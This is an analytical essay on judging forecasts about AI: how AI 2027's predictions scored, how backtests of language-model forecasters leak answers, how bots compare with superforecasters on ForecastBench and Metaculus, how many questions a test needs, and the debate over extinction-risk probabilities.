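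AI benchmarks don't all move together. In 2025, Cybench finished 20 points above the survey's median forecast and SWE-bench Verified finished seven points below. A general bet on fast progress wouldn't explain a forecaster getting both right, or correctly expecting progress in some area to stay slow.

Some of the *AI 2027* group passed part of this test. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that among the 413 people ranked in the 2025 survey, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 people who, like him, answered before o3 came out. Their best results relative to other forecasters included Cybench, where scores rose faster than the crowd expected, and public concern about AI, which rose more slowly. All three did worst on benchmarks where they overestimated progress, Vollmer on SWE-bench Verified and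 the other two on RE-Bench. The list includes only staff members who agreed to be named, so it may make the group look better than it was. Still, forecasters who always predicted fast change would not have done well on public concern.

The better argument for the optimists is that many of them explained beforehand why they expected fast progress. Todd wrote in March 2025 that four things would keep driving progress until 2028: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, giving models longer to think, and building tools that let them act as agents. All four are still working. If progress had been fast for some unrelated reason, or if one of the four had stalled, Todd's explanation would have been wrong even if the benchmark forecasts had been right. A forecast that comes with an explanation can be wrong in more ways, so it deserves more credit when it holds up.

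Reasons given in advance are a weaker safeguard than they seem, though. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010, because computing power was growing exponentially. The growth continued, but the abilities didn't arrive by then. Even a correct reason doesn't distinguish forecasting skill from having paid attention early. In 2021 few people outside the AI companies were watching how models improved with size, and those who were had an advantage over a typical expert. Thousands of people now extrapolate these trends, so doing so may no longer beat the median forecast.

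How forecasters revise their views is also some evidence. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their expected dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Someone who was simply attached to a fast future would not have moved them later. The revisions were in line with their own grades, in which reality ran behind the scenario in February and caught up by July.

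The claims that made *AI 2027* famous are still untested. The scores so far cover test results, revenue and spending. The scenario's central event, AI taking over its own development and surpassing humans within a year, was always set for later. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the original pace this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Being roughly right about revenue in 2025 is a reason to take that forecast seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an AI that can write all of a company's code would take one year or ten to surpass everyone who works there.

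## Testing AI systems as forecasters on past questions

Developers of forecasting systems based on language models usually want to know within days whether a change has helped, but questions about the future take months or years to resolve. Most therefore rely on backtests. They choose a past date, try to limit the system to information from before it, and ask about events whose outcomes are already known.

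People find it hard to ignore an outcome they know, as Fischhoff's experiments showed. The outcome can also reach a language model unnoticed, because developers train models on much of the internet and often let them search the web during the test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found several kinds of such leaks in published backtests.

### Questions that give away the answer

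The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers, because a backtest can only include questions whose answers are already known. For example, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a fair question in 2021. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a backtest run in 2025, the answer has to be no.

A 2024 backtest by Danny Halawi and colleagues used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. Some could have stayed open for years, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Such a question resolves early only if the event happens, so including it in the test reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset, and at least 10% of those in PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark, had answers that could be inferred this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible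 answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Other developers have a language model write questions from old news articles. Because news mostly reports things that happened, this can produce questions nobody would have asked beforehand. For example, one benchmark includes a question about whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate, by subjective judgment, that over 90% of that benchmark's questions are too specific in this way.

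One experiment measured how much the questions' wording alone revealed by training a small 2021 language model on some of the benchmark's questions and testing it on later ones, without any news. It answered up to 80% of four-option questions correctly, where guessing gets 25%. On yes/no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing gets 50%, the same approach got only 55% and 59%.

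### Search results from the future

A forecasting system needs recent news, so developers usually give it a search engine and set a date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, collecting about 100 pages for each. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of the questions with Google and 55% with DuckDuckGo.

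One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a 2016 article whose text didn't reveal the answer, but its list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was labeled as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023.

El Lahib and colleagues then gave an OpenAI model 93 questions for which Google had returned pages that leaked the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with only pages that didn't leak the answer, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%. With pages that strongly leaked the answer, its score was 0.108. Nearly all the benefit of searching in this test therefore came from the leaks. An average backtest would be inflated by less, because the researchers chose these 93 questions for having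 leaked.

Deleting the leaking pages doesn't fully solve the problem, because today's search engine still ranks the old pages that remain. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although a forecaster in 2018 would have had no reason to single it out.

### What the model already knew

Developers publish a cut-off date for each model, when its training data supposedly ends, but these dates are approximate. OpenAI's GPT-4o normally gave its cut-off as October 2023 and answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues stated in the prompt that the cut-off was November, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. They add that this may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October.

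*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that telling a model to ignore what it knows is a poor substitute for not knowing it. Using only questions that resolve after the model's release is much safer, but new models come out so often that few such questions resolve before the model is obsolete.

Even a partial leak of the outcome can greatly improve a forecaster's score. Suppose an honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, for a squared error of 0.36. If a vague trace of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by 75%, to 0.09. In general, moving a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive this formula in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* and conclude that leaks inflate scores most on questions whose outcomes were surprising.

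The usual check for memorised answers is whether a model does better on questions from before its training cut-off than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie showed that a model can fail this check without having memorised anything. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cut-offs, so none could have memorised an answer, and split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score, because a model knows more about the months just after its training than about later ones.

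One suggested test for leakage is to look for a sudden jump in error at the training cut-off, since without leakage a model's accuracy should decline gradually. Another is to compare the model with one whose training ended before the questions resolved. These tests showed no significant leakage in five models that the usual check would have flagged as suspicious. They could have missed a small leak, but the evidence doesn't justify dismissing every backtest as contaminated.

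### The "superhuman" forecaster of 2024

In 2024 Long Phan and three colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, released a report titled *LLMs are superhuman forecasters*. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, reports Brier scores of 0.0934 for the AI and 0.0952 for the human crowd on 177 past questions. The AI scored better than the crowd only after the researchers rescaled its probabilities.

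That is a tiny lead. If the two squared errors typically differed by 0.1 on each question, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.0075 over 177 questions, four times the reported one. Halawi questioned whether the model's training had stopped at its stated cut-off. The system discarded search results that obviously contained later information, but some can get past such a filter. Paleka and colleagues point out that removing the others can also help the system, because the filter may discard an updated article whose earlier version would have misled a forecaster at the time.

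An attempt to reproduce the result failed. In the live tournament that Metaculus ran between July and September 2024, a team of the best bots did clearly worse than a team of professional forecasters. The tournament didn't test Phan's system directly, and professionals are harder to beat than a crowd. Paleka and colleagues also say they have no proof that the flaws they found would have lowered anyone's score. The weaker claim that language models had become fairly good forecasters, which Halawi's group had also reported, still held up.

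A year later, *AIA Forecaster* made a stronger claim, reporting a score of 0.108 against 0.111 for the median superforecaster on two sets of questions that had already resolved. The paper also reported leaks in 1.65% of the system's search results. Its live test compared the system with market prices instead of superforecasters, and the paper acknowledged that 64 markets were too few to show which was more accurate.

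### Questions that are still open

A live test rules out leaks, because nobody knows the answers when the systems make their forecasts. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) set up a regularly updated collection of 1,000 unresolved questions and put 200 of them to superforecasters and members of the public. About half the question types ask whether a figure in a database, such as a share price, will rise. The others come from forecasting sites and prediction markets.

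The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in autumn 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. The institute extended the trend and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in March 2026 the superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where always saying 50% gets 50 and perfect foresight gets 100. By July the leading system, Cassi AI's, was slightly ahead of them on those questions. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that several systems had probably caught up overall because their scores did not differ significantly from the superforecasters', but this doesn't prove that they are equally accurate. If the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were as accurate as the superforecasters,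 a gap as large as the one observed would turn up about one time in seven.

The superforecasters had last answered in 2024, on different questions, so the organisers have to adjust for difficulty. They estimate each question's difficulty from the scores of the forecasters who answered it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model answered questions from both years. It scored 0.15 on the 2024 set, where superforecasters scored 0.10, and 0.13 on the 2026 set, where a new system scored 0.09. The second set looks easier by 0.02, so the new system's adjusted score is 0.11, slightly worse than the superforecasters'. This assumes the older model was equally good both times. If its knowledge was out of date by 2026, the second set was easier than it looks, and the adjusted score makes the new system look better than it is. The institute warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over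 time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally forecast and update as a team. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but experiments from its own project support the point about teams. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post had made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a whole group of superforecasters was unfair to the model.

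Metaculus avoids the problem of old baselines by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the opposing team by their results on other questions, so they could not have been selected for luck on these 99. To score the bot team on each question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

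| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | includes 0 |

The summer figure in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, amounts to a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, in August. De Neufville works with a company that makes a forecasting bot.

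### Copying the crowd

A bot can match a crowd's forecasts by copying them. ForecastBench gives systems the current market price for some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's 527 forecasters with those prices. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than they would have by repeating the price. If all 527 were no better than the price, about 26 would still pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. After a correction for the number of tests, none was reliably better than the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

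So a system can tie with superforecasters on market questions without adding anything to the market. For someone who can see a good market price, the system's score matters less than how much it improves on that price. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into a backtest. It replays old Polymarket questions, lets the model read only Reddit posts dated before the forecast, and scores the model against the market price on the forecast date. The posts come from a frozen archive, which also deals with the search problem. But according to *FinForesight* (2026), it remains unclear, at least for finance, whether even careful backtests predict live performance.

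### What a high rank can hide

Many questions in a test can depend on one event, such as an election, which makes forecasters who gamble on that event more likely to rank first. In a simplified example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss decides whether every event in a test has a two-thirds chance or a one-third chance. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A forecaster who bets on the first possibility and always says 67% scores 0.22 if the bet is right and 0.33 if it's wrong, which is worse on average. But if other forecasters bet the opposite way, one of the gamblers will always beat the honest forecaster. Paleka and colleagues recommend repeating the test over several separate periods.

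The mix of questions also affects scores. About half of one ForecastBench question pool, 3,220 of 6,402, came from a database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. Average Brier scores also give little weight to rare events. Suppose half the questions concern events with a 5% chance and half concern events with a 50% chance. Someone who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores 0.125. Someone with no special knowledge of rare events who cuts the error on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better score, about 0.10. Ranking by calibration can even favor the less useful forecaster. For example, giving 1% to each of 100 cardinals who could become pope looks better calibrated than giving 10% to each of five favorites, one of whom wins.

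AI systems that forecast well on ordinary questions may do less well on the ones that matter for policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in early summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September.

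### Averaging machines

Averaging forecasts helps to the extent that their errors differ, and different models tend to make the same errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 300 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated, even between models built by different companies. The correlation was highest among the larger and more accurate models, which are the ones a forecaster would choose to average.

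If every pair of models has errors with correlation ρ, n equally good models are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones and 274 are worth 2.0. With a correlation of 0.1, ten are worth 5.3 and 274 are worth 9.7.

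A test on Colombian law shows how shared errors defeat a vote, although it didn't involve forecasting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. (Choosing the best model after the fact flatters it somewhat.)

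Averaging did better in the Metaculus results. In spring 2026 the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, while a team of the ten best scored −0.3. The weaker bots in the larger teams pulled the median away from the good forecasts. Shared errors explain why the gains from adding bots stop, but they wouldn't make a larger team worse.

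The same results allow a rough comparison with people. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot individually, yet the professional and bot teams finished almost level, so averaging must have helped the bots more. Individual bots' forecasts may have contained more random error for averaging to remove. The bots' errors may still have been correlated. Among bots whose makers answered a survey, the ten best all used a version of GPT-5, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, so a mistake built into that model could have affected the whole team. The 376 people who judged 1,200 claims, by contrast, did not all rely on one source.

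That difference may be shrinking, because human forecasters now consult language models too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately ask the same source. People in the earlier experiments on social influence could see that they were reacting to each other's answers, but forecasters who each consult the same chatbot may think they are answering independently. Someone who averages their forecasts would have no way to tell that they shared a source.

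## What to require before relying on aggregated forecasts about AI

Most faults in an aggregated forecast are hard to see in the final number. Ten people who all consulted the same chatbot may submit ten similar forecasts, and their average will look just like the average of ten independent opinions. A median of 60% looks the same whether the organisers chose to use the median beforehand or picked it afterwards because it did best. Anyone who means to act on an aggregated forecast about AI therefore has to ask how people produced it and insist on six things.

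### Before the answers arrive

Organisers should publish each question, and the rule that will resolve it, before they collect any forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe a clairvoyance test, under which somebody who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, collected old forecasts that fail the test. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have produced "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Graders could disagree about whether that includes a program that passes IQ tests and does nothing else.

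Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people aged 15 and over. A resolution rule should therefore specify the data source and what happens if that source stops publishing.

They should also keep every forecast, including those on questions they later annul, and set a date for checking them. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range forecasting studies had ever checked how accurate the forecasts were.

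The third thing to fix in advance is the aggregation rule. Tetlock and his co-authors compared a plain average with a more elaborate method that estimates how much information forecasters share. The elaborate method was more accurate for forecasts 5 and 10 years ahead, and the plain average was slightly better at 25 years. Anyone who could choose the rule after seeing the results could report whichever was more accurate for each period. Organisers who want to try several rules can name one as the main result and report the others alongside it.

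### Scores and rivals

The scoring rule should be "proper", which means that it gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability someone gave to what happened. The two treat rare events very differently. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend the logarithmic score for forecasts of catastrophes. However, a single 0% on something that happens gets an infinite penalty. About 65% of the answers in their own data were zeros, and they had to change them all to 1% before they could use this score.

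The method also needs a strong baseline for comparison, recorded when the forecasts are made. Muehlhauser suggests polling well-educated people at that time or extending the existing trend in a straight line, but found that old studies often lacked such baselines. For most questions about AI capabilities, forecasters should have to beat the extended trend, and also the market price when one exists.

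### How many questions it takes

Suppose two methods answer the same questions, and one has a Brier score that is better by d on average. Call the standard deviation of the question-by-question difference s. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of noticing a real one. On a bell curve those choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of independent questions needed is

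n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d².

With s = 0.2 and d = 0.05, this gives 126 questions. The number rises quickly as the gap shrinks:

| True difference in Brier score | Independent questions needed, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 126 |
| 0.04 | about 200 |
| 0.02 | about 780 |
| 0.01 | about 3,100 |

The Metaculus community beat a base rate on AI questions by about 0.04. In autumn 2025, the superforecasters beat the best AI model by 0.02.

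The value of s depends on how much the two methods disagree. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that luck contributes no more to s than the typical difference between the two forecasters' probabilities, so 0.2 suits forecasters who are often 20 percentage points apart. If they typically differ by 10 points, a score gap of more than 0.02 over 100 questions is hard to explain by luck.

Small differences between good forecasters therefore take many predictions to measure. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which tests AI agents against market prices, calculates that it would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to detect edges of 0.003 to 0.008. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament to test whether AI forecasters improve by discussing their answers. In one of its set-ups, the test could reliably detect only effects at least about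 two and a half times as large as the one the researchers observed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating beforehand how many questions a test needs. If the number of questions is fixed, researchers can use the same formula to find the smallest difference the test could detect and decide whether it is worth running.

All of this assumes independent questions, but the answers to AI questions tend to depend on the same general pace of progress. The formula for correlated forecasters, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), also applies to correlated questions. If every pair of questions has a correlation ρ of 0.1, 100 questions provide about as much information as nine independent ones. With nine independent questions, a test can reliably detect only Brier gaps of about 0.19 or more, and most real differences between methods are far smaller.

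Adding more questions of the same kind helps little, because with ρ = 0.1 they can never be equivalent to more than ten independent questions. Choosing questions of different kinds helps more. If the 100 questions form 20 unrelated groups of five, with a correlation of 0.1 only inside each group, they are equivalent to about 71 independent questions.

(The ρ that matters here is the correlation between the differences in score. Two forecasters who both bet on fast progress may be right or wrong together on every question, and the gap between them may still vary almost independently.)

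No published set of scored AI forecasts has close to 126 independent questions. The 2025 AI Digest survey had ten scorable questions, all about the same year.

### The same subject at the same distance

The last requirement is a track record on the same subject over a similar time span. The Good Judgment Project's record covers forecasts of well under a decade, and Muehlhauser noticed that people argue about longer-range forecasting almost entirely through anecdotes, with believers citing old predictions that look prescient and skeptics citing failed ones.

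Tetlock and his co-authors had something better. In 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to the project behind *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock had asked small groups of specialists and well-informed generalists how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. By 2022 all the answers were in. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, credits it with scoring a whole set of forecasts instead of cherry-picking a good or a bad one. These are the average Brier scores over the three time spans:

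| Subject | Specialists in the subject | Others | Always giving the share of events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Changes of border | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Both groups did better than the constant forecast in the last column, which nobody could have made at the time because it uses the answers. So both showed some skill at forecasting this far ahead. Specialists had a clear advantage on nuclear weapons and none on borders, where errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

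The evidence is thinner than the number of forecasts suggests. The statistical test for the nuclear specialists' lead uses 126 pairs of scores, but they come from only 23 countries and groups, each counted up to six times. Only three of these, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. The 1988 group had 13 people, four of them specialists. Tetlock and his co-authors acknowledge that they biased the study by choosing slow-moving subjects in a fairly calm period, and that forecasters had about a minute per country.

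As long as a catastrophe doesn't happen, whoever gives it the lowest probability gets the best score, whether or not that probability was right. This happened when the 1997 group estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists said 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, and the others said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, where lower is better. The specialists' better record also didn't help to choose between the two groups' longer-range forecasts, because both gave about 30% for the next 50 years and about 40% for the next 100.

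### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

If a forecast that AI will cause human extinction came true, no one would be left to score it, and a forecast that it won't happen by 2100 can't be confirmed for another 74 years. Forecasters have three partial substitutes for scoring, and they can use each to check something different.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into separate groups, and pay each person for coming close to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and get near the truth can best match its median by working hard and reporting an honest estimate.

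The weakness is that forecasters are rewarded only for agreeing with each other. In the paper's example, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win money if their forecasts match. They would win the same prize whether they all did serious modelling and said 500 million or all said zero without thinking. The paper shows that the lazy answer stops working if everybody knows that at least one participant will always do the work. Private information is also a problem, because someone who knows a fact that the other group doesn't is better off ignoring it. The paper's solution is to use large groups. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the fact, and they search independently, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

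In June 2021, researchers tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather, for the end of the month. The researchers randomly assigned people to compete on accuracy, to compete on closeness to a panel of superforecasters (the reciprocal group), or to enter a plain lottery. The typical error was almost identical in the accuracy and reciprocal groups and clearly larger in the lottery group. On a fuller measure that used each person's whole range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better than the reciprocal group. Paying people to match superforecasters therefore seems to work roughly as well as paying them for accuracy, at least on questions with answers a few weeks away.

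The experiment couldn't test what happens when the careful colleagues are all wrong, but a second study offers some evidence. In August 2020, two separate teams of top forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 pandemic policies would save. Their rankings of the policies were similar, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers took this as a good sign, and some later studies support parts of the ranking. But the same forecasters' median forecast for US deaths from COVID-19 in 2021 was about 110,000, and the actual toll had reached 317,000 by the end of September. Agreement between teams that read the same news shows that they reason alike. Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that everyone shares, and it rewards forecasters for making the same error as the others.

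Near-term indicators are events that could happen within a few years and whose likelihood depends on who is right about the distant future. They are useful only if the two sides give them different probabilities. If people who fear catastrophe give some event a 60% chance of happening by 2028 and people who don't give it 20%, the odds that the worried side is right should triple if the event happens and halve if it doesn't. If both sides say 50%, the outcome is no evidence about which side is right, however well they forecast it.

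Short-run questions that distinguish between long-run views are hard to find, and those in the AI Digest survey did not separate people who expected human-level AI by 2030 from the rest. Epoch AI suggests this is because people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. It contrasts Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects human-level AI to take decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes asking forecasters to judge which short-run questions would be the most revealing, and scoring those judgments reciprocally too.

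For METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI would advance and how it would affect society under several hypothetical conditions. Conditional forecasts can show which facts would change people's minds, but an evaluator can score them only if the condition occurs.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead anyone who reads them as advice. Karger and his co-authors explain this with mask mandates, which were more likely in places where more people were dying. To see the same problem with AI, suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an even chance that AI is very dangerous. A strict safety law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 40% either way, from 10% to 6% if AI is very dangerous and from 1% to 0.6% if it isn't. But governments pass the law 80% of the time if AI is dangerous and 20% of the time if it isn't. A perfect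 forecaster would then put the risk at 4.9% if the law passes and 2.8% if it doesn't, and a careless reader would conclude that the law nearly doubles the danger.

*Reciprocal Scoring* addresses this by asking what would happen if governments passed the law immediately, with everything else the same. That is the right question for a policymaker, but no government will pass a law because it appeared in a survey, so no one can score the answer against reality.

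### The dispute over extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that these substitutes don't make estimates of extinction risk reliable. They say there are only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is sound. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Another is to calculate from a theory, which works for asteroids because physicists know how often small ones hit the Earth and can extrapolate to large ones, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves the third way, which is to rely on the forecaster's judgment, backed by their record.

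Forecasts about AI differ widely between groups. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by AI before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures near zero. The wording of the question can matter even more. According to the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey*, people asked for a percentage gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. When the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and listed examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

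Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle who is right, because a forecaster's score barely changes when they exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead.

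Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and the number for the Brier score falls to roughly 80,000. It falls to roughly 800 if every question is about an event with a true chance below 1%. Gross exaggeration is even easier to catch. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, since accurate forecasts would produce that result only 5% of the time. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this kind of error undetectable. But the people who estimate extinction risk have no record on hundreds of rare events, and a record on coups or epidemics would be weak evidence of how well they forecast AI.

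Aggregating forecasts may not make them more accurate, because forecasters may share a bias. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what others will say, could make this worse now that the tournament's medians are public, since the easiest way to predict other people's forecasts is to start from those medians.

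Parts of their argument are weaker. They trust superforecasters' estimates more than AI experts' because, they say, forecasting specialists beat subject experts in past research. But Arb's review found little evidence for that, and the AI experts did better on the tournament's four AI questions. They also set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for governments, but it concerns who should bear the consequences of a mistake and doesn't make a low estimate any better supported than a high one.

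The best short reply to the essay came from a reader, who commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. By the same reasoning, nobody can be confident that restrictions would probably increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor also claim. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

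Officials act on some estimate of risk whether or not they write it down. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 1%, so an official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower. An official who calls the risk "negligible" is making the same judgment, but too vaguely for anyone to check or dispute.

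Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly answer that the "tenth" and the $100 trillion are also guesses. But a break-even calculation requires only enough information to tell whether the risk is above or below 1%, and the tournament's medians, 0.38% and 3%, fall on opposite sides of 1%. For a measure costing $1 billion with the same effect, the break-even point is 0.01%, and both medians are far above it.

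A single extinction probability is also a poor input to such a calculation, because it combines how dangerous the technology is with how well people will respond. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the suggestion to separate the overall figure from the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon under present conditions. An official deciding whether to act needs something closer to the second figure, since the first already includes the chance that officials will act.

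Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record of forecasting AI milestones is real evidence about future milestone forecasts, though they warn that milestones often mean less than their names suggest. In 2024 the Metaculus community gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that forecast because the question defined parity as doing well on graduate exams in three subjects.

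### When experts expect AGI

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's eighth round of forecasts, including one for AGI using a much more demanding definition. It requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047.

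Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median member of each group gave an 80% chance. The experts' range, on the same assumption, ran from a 25% chance by 2039 to a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. So the experts' even-odds date is in the late 2050s rather than 2050. (This is approximate, because the medians may belong to different people.)

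| Requirement | Does the AGI forecast meet it? |
|---|---|
| Question and resolution rule published first | Partly, because the definition is detailed but a vote of the panel decides |
| Every forecast kept | Yes, the institute publishes a full list of questions and forecasts |
| Aggregation rule fixed beforehand | Mostly, since it reports each group's median for dates, though it uses averages for its scale of AI's impact |
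| Proper scoring rule | Not in time to be useful |
| Strong comparator | No |
| Record in the same subject at the same distance | No |

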